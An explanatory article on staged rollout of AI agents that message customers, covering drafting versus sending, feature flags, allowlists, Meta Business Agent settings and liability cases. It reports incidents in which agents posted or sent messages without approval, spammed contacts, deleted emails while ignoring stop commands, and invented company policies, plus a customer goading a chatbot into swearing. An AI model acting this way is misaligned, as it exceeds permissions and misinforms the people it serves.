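# Staged rollout of AI systems that can message customers: pilot allowlists and two-step enablement

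## What these systems do and who is involved

Staged rollout means releasing a product to a few users first and to the rest later. Software companies have long done this, and some now do it with AI systems that write to a business's customers by chat, text message or email, or speak to them by phone. Such a system often starts with permission to message only named accounts or people, and someone may have to turn on more than one setting before it sends anything.

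A *contact-capable system* is an AI system that can deliver a message to a person outside the business without a human sending it. A program that writes replies and leaves them in a folder for staff is not contact-capable, however good the replies are.

These systems are already common. Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, announced in June in *Be There for Every Customer With Meta Business Agent* that more than one million businesses were using its agent to answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. It also reported over one billion active conversations with businesses every day across the three apps, but that figure covers all business chats, including those in which a person does the typing, so it doesn't show how many messages AI systems send. In a report the following month, Meta (2026) put weekly use of the agent at more than one million businesses and quoted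 a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will fully manage over 60% of companies' customer service interactions by 2028, compared with 20% in 2026. Both the usage figure and the forecast deserve some caution, because Meta was counting its own customers and chose which forecast to reprint.

### A question about a late order

Suppose a small online shop has connected an AI agent to its WhatsApp number. An agent is a program that can take actions, such as searching a database, as well as produce text. On a Tuesday evening, when no staff are working, a customer messages the shop to ask where her late boots are. The agent finds her order, uses the parcel's dispatch date and the shop's delivery policy to estimate when it will arrive, and replies that the boots should be there by Thursday. If she then asks for something outside its instructions, such as a refund, it passes the conversation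 to a member of staff.

According to Meta's technical documentation from July 2026, Meta Business Agent becomes the primary responder on a business's WhatsApp number once the business enables it. The agent answers from material the business has supplied, looks up orders or books appointments through the business's own systems, and hands over the conversation when needed.

A product may let an AI agent look up an order but not change it. *AI Agent is now available on WhatsApp in beta* (2026) is a release note from Gorgias, a company that sells support software to online shops. It describes an agent that can hold support conversations on WhatsApp but cannot cancel an order or change an address, because shoppers cannot yet prove their identity with a one-time code. An agent with those limits could discuss a customer's late boots with her but could not redirect them to her office.

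### Drafting, replying and starting contact

The shop could have limited the agent to *drafting*, where the system writes a message and a member of staff decides whether to send it. WABetaInfo's *Meta introduces AI Business Agent for WhatsApp worldwide*, an article on a site that follows changes to the app, lists three modes that a business can switch between from the chat bar. In "My reply", the AI takes no part. In "Suggestions", it proposes replies, and the user decides whether and when to send them. In the third mode, the agent joins the conversation itself. Under "Suggestions", the boots customer would wait until morning for her answer, but an employee could notice that Thursday is a public holiday before sending it.

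*Replying* means the system itself answers someone who wrote first. The customer chose the time and subject and expects a reply. The system can reach only as many people as write in.

*Starting contact* means that the system writes to someone who has not written to it, or who has stopped writing. A clear example is Sales Qualification Agent, part of Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Sales, which works through "leads", people who might buy something. Microsoft offers it in two modes, both of which research the lead and write an outreach email. In "Research-only" mode, the agent leaves the email for a salesperson. Only in "Research and engage" mode does it send the email, follow up and check the response for signs that the lead intends to buy. Switching to this mode may not improve the writing, but it extends a company's reach. Microsoft lists among the mode's intended uses that it "engages hundreds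 of leads at once".

WhatsApp uses a time limit to distinguish replying to a customer from starting contact. Under Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, last updated in September 2026, a business may reply in its own words for 24 hours after the customer's latest message. Each new message from the customer restarts the 24 hours. Outside that window, and whenever the business starts a conversation, it may use only a template, which is a message form that Meta has approved in advance. The business must also have the person's phone number or username and their permission to send messages.

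In the boots example, the customer wrote at nine on Tuesday, so the agent may tell her whatever it finds until nine on Wednesday. If she writes nothing more and the carrier reports on Thursday that it has lost the parcel, she would surely want to know, but the shop now needs a template to tell her. Although the conversation began with her question, more than a day has passed, so the message counts as contact started by the shop.

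### Why products often release them in that order

Many products let the AI system draft messages before it can send any, and some then let it reply to customers before it can contact customers first. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Sales* notice to administrators describes sending as a new ability for a sales agent that could already draft messages.

Part of the explanation is technical. A draft only has to be displayed, while an email needs an address to send from and a way to handle replies. Inogic's *How the Sales Qualification Agent Transforms Lead Management in Dynamics 365*, a guide from a firm that works with Microsoft's software, notes that the sending mode requires a shared mailbox with its own synchronisation settings. It uses the research-only mode for its demonstration because that mode needs no such changes. Starting contact also requires permission, as the WhatsApp rules show.

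Drafting also lets a business see the system's mistakes before its customers do. Inogic recommends the research-only mode to organisations that are still evaluating the AI before they let it communicate with outsiders on its own. WhatSnap's *Agent Modes*, the manual of a small vendor of WhatsApp agents, suggests having a human press send while a team is "building trust in the AI", then moving to full automation. This advice is sensible, but it comes from companies that sell or install the products, and it is not measured evidence that businesses following this order send fewer bad messages.

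Not every product follows this pattern. Microsoft's sales agent goes straight from drafting messages to starting contact, and gains the ability to answer replies in the same step. In June, Meta announced that it was opening the agent that replies to customers to businesses of all sizes. It limited another function, which gives the owner a morning summary of overnight chats, to selected businesses and a waiting list, even though that function sends customers nothing. Vendors evidently hold features back for several reasons, not only because of the risk to the person who receives the message.

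### The vendor, the deploying business and the recipient

The case of the late boots involves three parties. The *vendor* supplies the AI system. The *deploying business*, here the shop, uses it to deal with customers. The *recipient* is the person who gets the message. The company that runs the messaging channel, which may also be the vendor, has a say too. If the shop uses Gorgias' agent on WhatsApp, Gorgias is the vendor and Meta runs the channel, whereas Meta fills both roles if the shop uses Meta Business Agent.

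Only the vendor and the deploying business need to consent to switching the system on. The vendor decides which businesses may have it. Meta's documentation for larger WhatsApp accounts excludes finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services, and limits access to businesses in countries that Meta has authorised. Within those limits, the deploying business sets up the agent and enables it. A shop that uses the ordinary WhatsApp Business app can also choose who the agent responds to. Meta's *Grow your business with an AI agent that responds like you* lists the options as everyone, new customers only, or customers who arrive from advertisements.

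In a larger company, several people share the work of running the system. For Microsoft's sales agent, an administrator handles the configuration, sellers receive the promising leads, and a supervisor does the monitoring. A salesperson who has to apologise for a strange email may never have seen the screen where a colleague turned sending on.

Recipients have no such switch, and their remedies come only with the message or after it. In business chats that use its AI, Meta promises to label AI-generated responses and to provide one command for giving feedback and another for deleting the conversation. Recipients can also block or report the business.

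A bad message usually harms the recipient first. If the agent gives the wrong delivery date for a pair of boots, the customer may wait at home on the wrong day or buy a second pair. The shop then receives the complaint and may lose the sale. Under the WhatsApp policy, Meta may also reduce the number of messages a business can send when enough people block or report it. The same policy makes the business solely responsible for lawfully obtaining the recipient's permission.

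The vendor is the party least exposed to the harm. Meta warns customers that AI responses "may be inaccurate or inappropriate" and that any guidance in them is a suggestion with no guaranteed outcome. A vendor will still presumably lose shops if its agents embarrass them. But the parties with more control over whether the system can send messages are generally less exposed to the harm, so it matters who may turn sending on, and for whom.

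### Feature flags, pilots and full release

Vendors commonly control access with a *feature flag*, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release of the software. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), a standard account of the technique, explains that programmers keep both the old behaviour and the new one in the program, which checks the flag each time it reaches that point to decide which to run. For the boot shop, the program might check the flag just after the agent has written its answer, then send the answer to the customer if the flag is on or to a staff inbox if it is off.

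The check can also depend on who is making the request, so a vendor can install identical software for ten thousand shops and let it send messages for only twelve of them. Engineers describe this as separating deployment, which puts the code in place, from release, which lets people use it. Hodgson describes long-lived flags that serve as "kill switches", letting operators shut off part of a live system within moments. In a system that can message customers, such a switch would stop further messages but could not recall those already sent.

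Each flag adds a second code path that somebody must test and maintain, so Hodgson advises teams to keep the number of flags down and to remove most release flags within a week or two. Flags that record who has permission to use a feature may stay for years. A setting that governs whether an AI system may write to customers could easily become one of these long-lived flags.

A *pilot* is a period of real use with a deliberately small group before wider release. It differs from testing because the customers are real, so a wrong answer about a product can reach someone who has paid for it. For testing, Meta lets a shop owner chat with the agent in a test mode before it goes live, and Microsoft evaluated parts of its sales agent on curated datasets and invented sales leads.

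"Deliberately" also matters, because Hodgson distinguishes showing a feature to a random sample of users, such as one in a hundred, from showing it to specific people the company has picked. A pilot with named shops is the second kind, and twelve shops that volunteered may not be much like the other 9,988.

Some products make a pilot hard to arrange. Microsoft allows each organisation only one mode of its sales agent, so a company cannot let the agent send messages to a few leads while it only drafts them for the rest. The company would have to narrow the criteria by which the agent selects leads, for example by region or source, and leave the other leads to its staff. According to Microsoft's *Upgrade your Sales Qualification Agent*, if the trial goes badly, the company has no supported way to return to the research-only mode, in which the agent only drafts.

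*Full release* means that every business eligible under the vendor's rules may turn the system on. Those rules can exclude trades and countries, as Meta's do, and an eligible business may leave the agent off or limit it to suggesting replies. A business can also run its own pilot of a fully released product. The boot shop, for example, might enable a product that a million others already use but let it answer only new customers for the first month.

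## Why sending a message is restricted more than drafting one

A shop that keeps its agent to drafts, or lets it answer only new customers, gives up some of what it paid for. The case for doing so anyway rests on four premises about a message that an AI system sends by itself:

1. Nobody can reliably recall the message once it has gone.
2. The message speaks in the business's name and can bind it.
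3. One fault can repeat across thousands of conversations.
4. The harm falls on someone who did not configure the system.

A business should make a separate, deliberate decision before the system sends anything, and should start with few recipients. The reasons for this caution don't apply to drafts, at least while staff read what they approve, because an employee can delete a bad draft before any customer relies on it. A thousand bad drafts waste a lot of staff time, but that burden falls on the company that chose the system rather than on its customers. An employee who presses send without reading removes this protection.

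In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could view sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. If the answer had remained a draft, the engineer might have caught the mistake, or might have approved it anyway. No customer received the message, and a Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data.

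### Calling a message back

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers for chores such as clearing inboxes and booking restaurants. Boyd first had it compile a news digest and email it to him at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Bloomberg Law reported the story on 4 February in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), which The Star reprinted as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*.

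OpenClaw was acting as a personal assistant here, not as a business's support agent, and the description of the incident comes from the user. Bloomberg did not report what the messages said, how long the burst lasted or what caused it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that the tool was "simply not done yet" but disputed that he had released it too early.

If Boyd's account is right, it fits the first premise well. He later changed OpenClaw's code to make it safer, which may protect his contacts from another burst of messages but can't undo the first. When the agent only emailed him a digest, a bad one would have wasted a minute of his time, but access to iMessage let its mistakes reach other people's phones.

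A business can still correct a message after sending it. Several messaging apps let senders delete recently sent messages, and businesses send corrections every day. If the boot shop's agent promises delivery on Thursday and an employee writes early on Wednesday to change it to Friday, the customer probably loses nothing.

But the shop has to notice the mistake, and the correction has to reach the customer before she acts on the original message. If she has already stayed at home on Thursday, an apology that evening won't give her the day back. A correction is also another message from the same sender. If Boyd had apologised to the random contacts, they would have received another unexpected message from a number they had good reason to ignore. A business can often repair the damage from a bad message but can't count on it, so the first premise holds in a modest form.

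### Speaking in the business's name

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto the next day, applied for the reduced rate within the week and spent months trying to get the money.

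British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal treated it as a case of *negligent misrepresentation*, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

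Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one section of a website is accurate and another is not. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

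The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a single loss. It did not find that the chatbot had bound Air Canada to a contract or changed its fare rules, and it did not order the airline to accept late claims from anyone else. The sum was close to what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer, so the distinction between compensation and a binding contract made little practical difference to Moffatt. It could matter a great deal to a business facing ten thousand such customers. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal analysis, makes the same distinction, noting that a wrong answer may leave the contract unchanged and still mislead the customer or cause the company to miss a legal deadline.

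Lawyers and journalists may have made too much of this case. Hedley's 2024 email to an academic discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision that treated the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on terms in its tariff (the document that sets out its conditions of carriage) without giving the tribunal a copy of them, so a better-prepared company might do better. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) acknowledges that the decision doesn't bind courts in England and Wales, but says an English court would probably approach a similar dispute in the same way. And 812 dollars is a trivial sum for an airline, which could rationally let its chatbot talk to customers and pay the occasional claim.

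A more recent ruling makes the premise harder to dismiss. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a post on a technology consultancy's blog, describes a decision of the Regional Court of Munich on 9 June 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable. It also rejected the argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Air Canada had similarly argued, without success, that the correct information was there for anyone who looked. The Munich case differs in that it concerned search summaries rather than customer service messages, and the false statements harmed the publishers they described rather than a customer who relied on them.

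The law is less settled on promises that a business never meant to make. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that businesses should be responsible for their chatbots' promises under *apparent authority*. This doctrine can bind a company to what its representative agreed to if the company's own conduct made the representative seem authorized to agree to it. In the article's opening example, taken from a social media post, a customer of a small British business obtained an 80% discount and placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business then cancelled. One post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a company clearly can refuse to keep such a promise and leave the customer to decide whether to contest the refusal.

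Disclaimers may not settle the matter either, since Legal 500 lists which warnings will be effective as an open question. A business that uses another company's agent must also work out who finally pays. *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), a guide from the law firm Barnes Law, points to the contract between the business and its AI supplier, which the customer will probably never see.

An AI system's messages can also harm the company that uses it even when no court is involved. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that it was logging them out when they switched between devices. One user asked why and received an email from "Sam" that, according to eWeek, presented "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI support bot, and Cursor had no such rule.

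Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, corrected the error on Reddit. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We have no such policy." He told users they could use Cursor on several machines and attributed the email to "a front-line AI support bot". Truell later apologised on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), he said there that the company had refunded the user and that the logouts came from a change meant to make login sessions more secure.

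The correction was very clear, but the false policy had already spread on both sites. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported a wave of cancellations based on users' own accounts, without a count. It is unclear whether the subscribers who left objected to the supposed policy, the logouts or a bot with a human name. The email was probably believable because it explained a fault that users really were having.

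### One fault, many conversations

Boyd's experience only partly supports the third premise. Granting access once led to more than 500 messages, far more than a person would type before noticing a problem. Those 500 went to two people, though, and Bloomberg gave no figure for the other contacts. The case shows that one permission can produce hundreds of messages, but not that one mistake can reach thousands of separate customers.

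*OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) explains that OpenClaw decides for itself when to use its add-ons and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can quickly become a serious one. It can also be hard to stop. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she described watching it delete hundreds of them while ignoring her messages telling it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue's agent was deleting emails, but a business whose agent was messaging customers at that speed would also have to rush to stop it.

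The documented mistakes by businesses' own systems are mostly smaller. In July 2026, a customer of Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, received an email announcing that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, CX Foundation (2026) reported. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it instead of passing the question to a human. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* treats the incident as part of a growing pattern, but this error seems to have reached one person. The Air Canada case also involved one customer, Moffatt. The airline admitted the chatbot's "misleading words" almost three months after the conversation, and the tribunal's decision contains no count of any other passengers who had received the same advice.

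Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, is a clearer example of repetition. A February 2026 Mint article, *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’*, traced Olive's odd remarks about its mother to scripts that people had written years earlier. Any entry that looked like a birthdate probably triggered the remarks, so every shopper who typed one could get the same remark. Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items, which matters more to someone on a tight budget.

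Who Gives A Crap's typo is a reminder that human agents also err. A tired employee might have confirmed the wrong price too. On the day of the booking, Moffatt also spoke by telephone to an Air Canada representative, who quoted a fare of about $380. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule against late claims. The tribunal seems to have made a mistake as well. The two fares in its decision add up to $1,640.36, but it used $1,630.36 and so awarded Moffatt ten dollars too little.

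Even with the same error rate, though, an AI system can be more likely than human staff to misinform many customers at once. Suppose the boot shop grows to twenty support staff who each answer 50 chats a day, and one chat in ten concerns the returns period. If each employee has a 5% chance of having learned the wrong period, then on average one employee has it wrong and misinforms five customers a day. An AI system answering the same chats with the same 5% chance of having the wrong period also misinforms five customers a day on average, but it has a 95% chance of misinforming nobody and a 5% chance of misinforming all 100 who ask. For the staff to misinform even 50, ten of them would need to have independently learned the wrong period, which has a probability of roughly one in a hundred million.

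The figures are invented, and staff do not always err independently, since a wrong line in a training manual can mislead all twenty. A language model may also give the wrong period in some chats and the right one in others. The example still shows why starting small helps. If the system handles only 50 chats on its first day, it gives five customers the wrong period, and if one of them complains, the shop can fix the fault before it affects everyone else.

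Ordinary software can also send many messages before anyone notices. Pulse Software apologised to its customers after a system outside its live service sent them repeated emails over a weekend, during internal security testing. The company stopped the emails as soon as it found the problem, but apparently the weekend was over by then. An AI system can make the same mistake, and it can also write a new, incorrect message for each recipient.

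### People who never touched the settings

Steinberger told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks, and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines. This is a partial defence against a complaint from Boyd, but not against one from his wife or the contacts who received spam, because nobody had asked them to read the guidelines.

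A small test group doesn't solve this problem by itself. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a personal assistant that sent emails without its users' consent during a private test in San Francisco. Unlike the users, the people who received the emails presumably hadn't agreed to try the product. An AI system generated the entry's summary, so its details may be inaccurate.

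Someone could object that this premise would count against nearly everything a business does. Customers don't train the call-centre staff or choose the delivery firm, but they can still be harmed when either fails. Sometimes the business comes off worse than the customer. A man looking for a missing parcel got no help from the chatbot of DPD, a British delivery firm, so he got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company. He came away with an amusing story, but the exchange brought DPD bad publicity. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* describes another case, in which Virgin Money's chatbot reprimanded a customer for using the word "Virgin", which was silly but hardly harmful.

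The law can also move the cost back to the business, as it did in Moffatt's case, and the business can insure against it. PYMNTS reported that Lloyd's of London launched cover in May 2025 for companies whose customers sue them over a faulty AI product.

These are good points, but compensation is slow and covers only the people who pursue it. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, waited fifteen months from the conversation to the decision for 812 dollars. Most people would have given up sooner, and almost nobody would bring a claim over an afternoon spent waiting for boots. Insurance pays the business when someone sues, but it doesn't help customers who never do. The fourth premise applies to human staff as well as AI, but it is still a reason to count the recipient's losses, which the person deciding whether to turn sending on may never hear about.

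### What customers lose by waiting

Restriction holds back good messages along with bad ones. A customer who writes to the boot shop at nine on Tuesday evening gets an answer within moments if the agent may reply, but waits perhaps twelve hours for the morning shift if it may only draft. *Per-message approval*, in which a human checks and releases each message, imposes this delay even when the draft is right. The customer is unlikely to complain, because she doesn't know that a correct answer is sitting in a staff inbox. A business that counts complaints will therefore see the harm from bad messages much more clearly than the harm from slow ones.

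The measured benefits of AI support are modest. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) tested an AI assistant in a field experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Access to the assistant, whether or not staff used it, cut the estimated time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2% (3.2 seconds) and the length of a chat by 1.1% (5.7 seconds). The share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%, and average ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear change in how many customers came back within three days, so the assistant apparently didn't resolve more problems.

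In this experiment, people still dealt with the customers. The boot shop could hope for similar gains from an agent that never sends anything, which somewhat weakens the case for letting it send. But the experiment did not compare an instant answer from an AI system with a human answer the next morning. The instant answer would save hours, which could be worth far more to the customer than six seconds off a chat.

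Businesses that let AI answer by itself claim much larger effects. In December 2025, eight months after Sam's email, Fortune (2025) reported Truell's statement that Cursor had automated roughly 80% of its employees' support tickets. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many of the answers were right. The recipients were Cursor's employees, who can ask a colleague when an answer looks strange and whose wasted time costs Cursor money. The fourth premise hardly applies to them, so the figure can't justify letting AI answer customers by itself.

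A rough calculation can help a business decide which messages to hold for review. Let *p* be the chance that a message is wrong, *c* the share of wrong messages that a reviewer would catch, *H* the harm done by a wrong message, and *D* the cost of the delay plus the reviewer's time. Holding the message is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *D*.

Suppose that 2% of the boot shop's messages are wrong, that a reviewer catches half of those, and that *D* is £1. If a wrong delivery date costs the customer £60 in lost time, review prevents an average of 60p of harm per message. That is less than the £1 it costs, so the shop should let the agent answer without review. If the message concerns a £650 refund, review prevents an average of £6.50 of harm and is worth the £1. These numbers are invented too, and a real business would have to estimate its own failure rate. The calculation also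 treats each message separately. When faults repeat, catching one early protects later customers as well, so more review is justified at the beginning than the formula implies.

Moffatt's question fits badly into either category. A wrong answer was expensive, but the flight was the next day, so a correct answer that spent two days in an approval queue would have been useless. When a wrong answer would be expensive and the question is urgent, it is better to pass the customer promptly to a person who knows the policy, which requires someone to be available. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

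## A documented example: Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp

Meta offers its Business Agent in two versions. One is part of the WhatsApp Business app and requires no programming. The other runs on phone numbers that a business manages through the Cloud API, a service that connects WhatsApp to the business's own software. Meta launched the Cloud API version on 1 July 2026, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*. This version has both an on/off setting and an allowlist.

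360dialog sells businesses a connection to the Cloud API, so it has an interest in the agent's success, but it also tests the agent and publishes the faults it finds. Suppose the boot shop has grown, moved its number to the Cloud API with 360dialog's help, and now wants the agent to answer its customers.

### The steps to a first reply

The shop first checks whether its number is eligible, which it can do before accepting any terms. Besides the rules on trade and country, Meta requires that the shop pass its verification checks, that WhatsApp has not restricted or banned the shop, and that no conflicting messaging product runs on the same number. 360dialog's *1. Check Eligibility* explains that a refusal comes with a written reason.

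For a while, a number might have failed the check because of its region. Meta released the agent region by region, starting with Brazil and reaching the European Union in mid-July 2026. 360dialog believes Meta has since lifted the restriction, but still lists region as a possible cause when a number in a new area fails.

Next, someone with access to the shop's business account at Meta accepts the AI terms. The shop can then *onboard* the number, which means Meta creates an agent for it. According to 360dialog's *2. Enable your agent*, the agent doesn't reply to customers yet.

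The shop now configures the agent by supplying opening hours, answers to common questions and a connection to its order system, and by writing "skills", which are instructions about tone and priorities. It can also have the agent send a follow-up between five minutes and 24 hours after a customer stops replying.

An automated review at Meta checks each skill. If a skill fails, Meta's system saves it as blocked and never applies it, even though the request to create it returned a success response. 360dialog's *Known limitations*, which the company last reviewed on 10 November 2026, lists this fault. Suppose the shop writes a skill telling the agent never to promise delivery on a public holiday, and the review rejects it. Unless someone checks the skill's status, the shop will believe the agent has the instruction while the agent keeps promising holiday deliveries.

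The shop then tests the agent by sending it invented questions and getting its replies back, without any WhatsApp message going out. 360dialog's *4. Test your Agent* advises businesses to try to make it fail with questions it can't answer, messages that tell it to ignore its instructions, and slow responses from the order system. A business can also save a set of scored test cases and rerun them after every change.

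In an earlier version, this test function returned replies only if the business had already opened the agent to everyone, so the business could not see the replies before customers did. Meta has since fixed this.

The shop then lists a few customers by phone number or WhatsApp user ID and turns the agent on only for them. When anyone else writes, the shop's staff or existing software handles the message as before. 360dialog's *5. Go live* recommends adding colleagues first, then friendly customers. Once the agent does well with this group, the shop adds a payment method and opens the agent to everyone.

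### Two settings, one request

The `rollout.enabled` setting turns the agent on or off, and `ai_audience` determines whether it answers only listed customers or everyone.

| `rollout.enabled` | `ai_audience` | Who gets replies from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| false | ALLOWLISTED_ONLY | Nobody |
| false | EVERYONE | Nobody |
| true | ALLOWLISTED_ONLY | Only customers on the allowlist |
| true | EVERYONE | Every customer who starts a new conversation, if the business has a payment method |

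Either setting can therefore keep the agent away from the general public, but a single request can change both, as the example in 360dialog's *6. Roll out to everyone* does. If the shop has already added a payment card, one programmer can run that example and take the agent from off to answering every customer, so having two settings doesn't guarantee that turning the agent on and opening it to everyone are separate decisions, or that two people are involved.

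A business doesn't have to write the request itself. 360dialog's *Onboarding options* describes how a business can connect an AI assistant such as Claude to its account and ask the assistant, in ordinary language, to set up the agent, test it and switch the audience to everyone. 360dialog tells businesses to review the assistant's work before going live, so those that follow this advice still make a decision, but the software doesn't require one.

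Omitting the audience setting from an update could also open the agent to everyone. 360dialog's *Update AI agent settings* lists EVERYONE as the default audience and states that each request replaces all the settings, so the sender should include every one. Yet the request 360dialog recommends for pausing the agent contains only the on/off setting.

360dialog says that pausing preserves the configuration, so the audience setting may well be kept. If it isn't, a shop could pause a pilot with that request, resume it with an equally short one, and accidentally open the agent to all its customers. Zernio, another company that connects businesses to WhatsApp, avoids this problem because its version of the function keeps the value of any setting the sender omits, according to its *Update agent settings*. A shop using 360dialog can state the audience in every request and read the settings back afterwards.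 A default of listed customers only would be safer, because the agent would then reach only those customers if a request omitted the audience.

### From twenty customers to all of them

The allowlist holds at most 20 entries per phone number, and trying to add a 21st returns an error. When the audience is EVERYONE, Meta's system ignores the list.

Suppose 3,000 people write to the boot shop each month. The pilot can include 20 of them at a time, and the next available setting includes all 3,000. 360dialog documents no setting for 200 people or for a tenth of conversations. The app version for small businesses does have an intermediate option, which lets the owner limit the agent to new customers. Meta may intend to fill the gap between 20 people and everyone, because the technical description of the on/off setting mentions "future gradual rollout fields".

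Until then, the shop could rotate the list. Replacing all 20 customers each week would bring 200 people into the pilot after ten weeks. That is slow, and the shop would never learn how it copes when hundreds of customers use the agent at once. 360dialog warns businesses to make sure staff can keep up with the chats the agent passes to them at full volume, and a group of 20 hardly tests that.

For a wider test, 360dialog suggests opening the agent to everyone on a dedicated test number. The boot shop could print a second number on the receipts for one range of boots and leave the agent off its main number. The size of the pilot would depend on how many people received those receipts. The second number would have to pass the eligibility check, and the shop would need a payment method because the audience is EVERYONE. The shop also could not choose the participants, since anyone who found the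 number could message it.

A spending cap could be another intermediate stage, though neither 360dialog nor Zernio presents it as one. A business can set a budget in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Meta (2026) estimated in a September pricing notice that one message typically uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, at $2 per million. A budget of 2.5 million tokens would stop the agent after roughly 100 to 125 messages and cost about $5.

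According to Zernio's *Meta Business Agent*, when the agent reaches the cap, it finishes its turn, stops replying and hands the conversation to a human until the next budget period begins. The cap would limit how many messages a fault could affect, but the shop couldn't choose which customers received them, and some customers would lose the agent partway through a conversation. The cap might still be worthwhile for a shop about to expand from 20 customers to 3,000.

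### Switching off and handing over

If the wider release goes badly, the shop can return to the allowlist or turn the agent off, which stops it in every conversation but keeps all the material the shop wrote. Both are easier than with Microsoft's sales agent, which has no supported way to go back to drafting.

Once turned back on, the agent answers only new conversations. Suppose the shop notices that the agent is giving the wrong returns period, switches it off, corrects the mistake and switches it back on an hour later. The agent won't reply again in chats that were in progress when it was switched off, so an employee has to find and finish them. This is inconvenient but may be for the best, because the agent may already have misinformed some of those customers and a person ought to check.

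Meta's system does not automatically notify a business's software when someone switches the agent on or off, so the software must read the settings to find out. If a manager turns the agent on without telling the staff, they may learn about it from a customer. Meta allows about 1,000 requests an hour for most functions, so the software could easily check once a minute and alert staff to any change.

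A business can also be unable to see what the agent writes. Jelou, a third company whose software works with the agent, receives copies of the conversations only if the business has subscribed to a particular data feed. Jelou's *Requirements and activation* explains that without the feed, the agent answers customers normally but Jelou stores nothing. A pilot without the feed would seem to run smoothly, but Jelou's users would have no history to review.

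The agent may also stop replying in a single chat because of a *handoff*, which passes the conversation to a human. A handoff happens when the agent has low confidence in its answer or detects what Meta calls an integrity violation, or when the customer asks for a person. Staff can also take over at any time by sending a message in the chat.

After a handoff, the agent stops replying in that conversation. Suppose the boots customer asks for a refund at ten past nine and the agent passes her to the staff, who have gone home. Ten minutes later she asks what time the shop opens. The agent could answer in seconds, but it doesn't reply, and she waits until morning. 360dialog therefore advises businesses to have people ready to take over chats even during the allowlist stage, when each customer is a twentieth of the pilot.

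Staff can return the conversation to the agent, but the agent then loses the earlier context, so the customer may have to give her order number or explain her problem again.

### Which requirements protect customers

A business must clear several obstacles before its agent can answer the public, and some of them protect customers. Verification and the exclusion of banned accounts should keep out some fraudsters, and the review of skills can block harmful instructions. The excluded trades include several in which bad advice could do serious damage, such as health and finance. However, Meta's overview gives no reasons for the exclusions, and legal caution could explain them equally well.

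Accepting the terms is a contractual step, and the payment method lets Meta charge for messages. Meta now exempts the allowlist stage from the payment requirement so that a business can test before it arranges billing. For a time after charging began on 1 August, Meta required a credit line even for allowlist testing, which obstructed cautious launches because a shop had to arrange credit before it could try the agent on one employee's phone.

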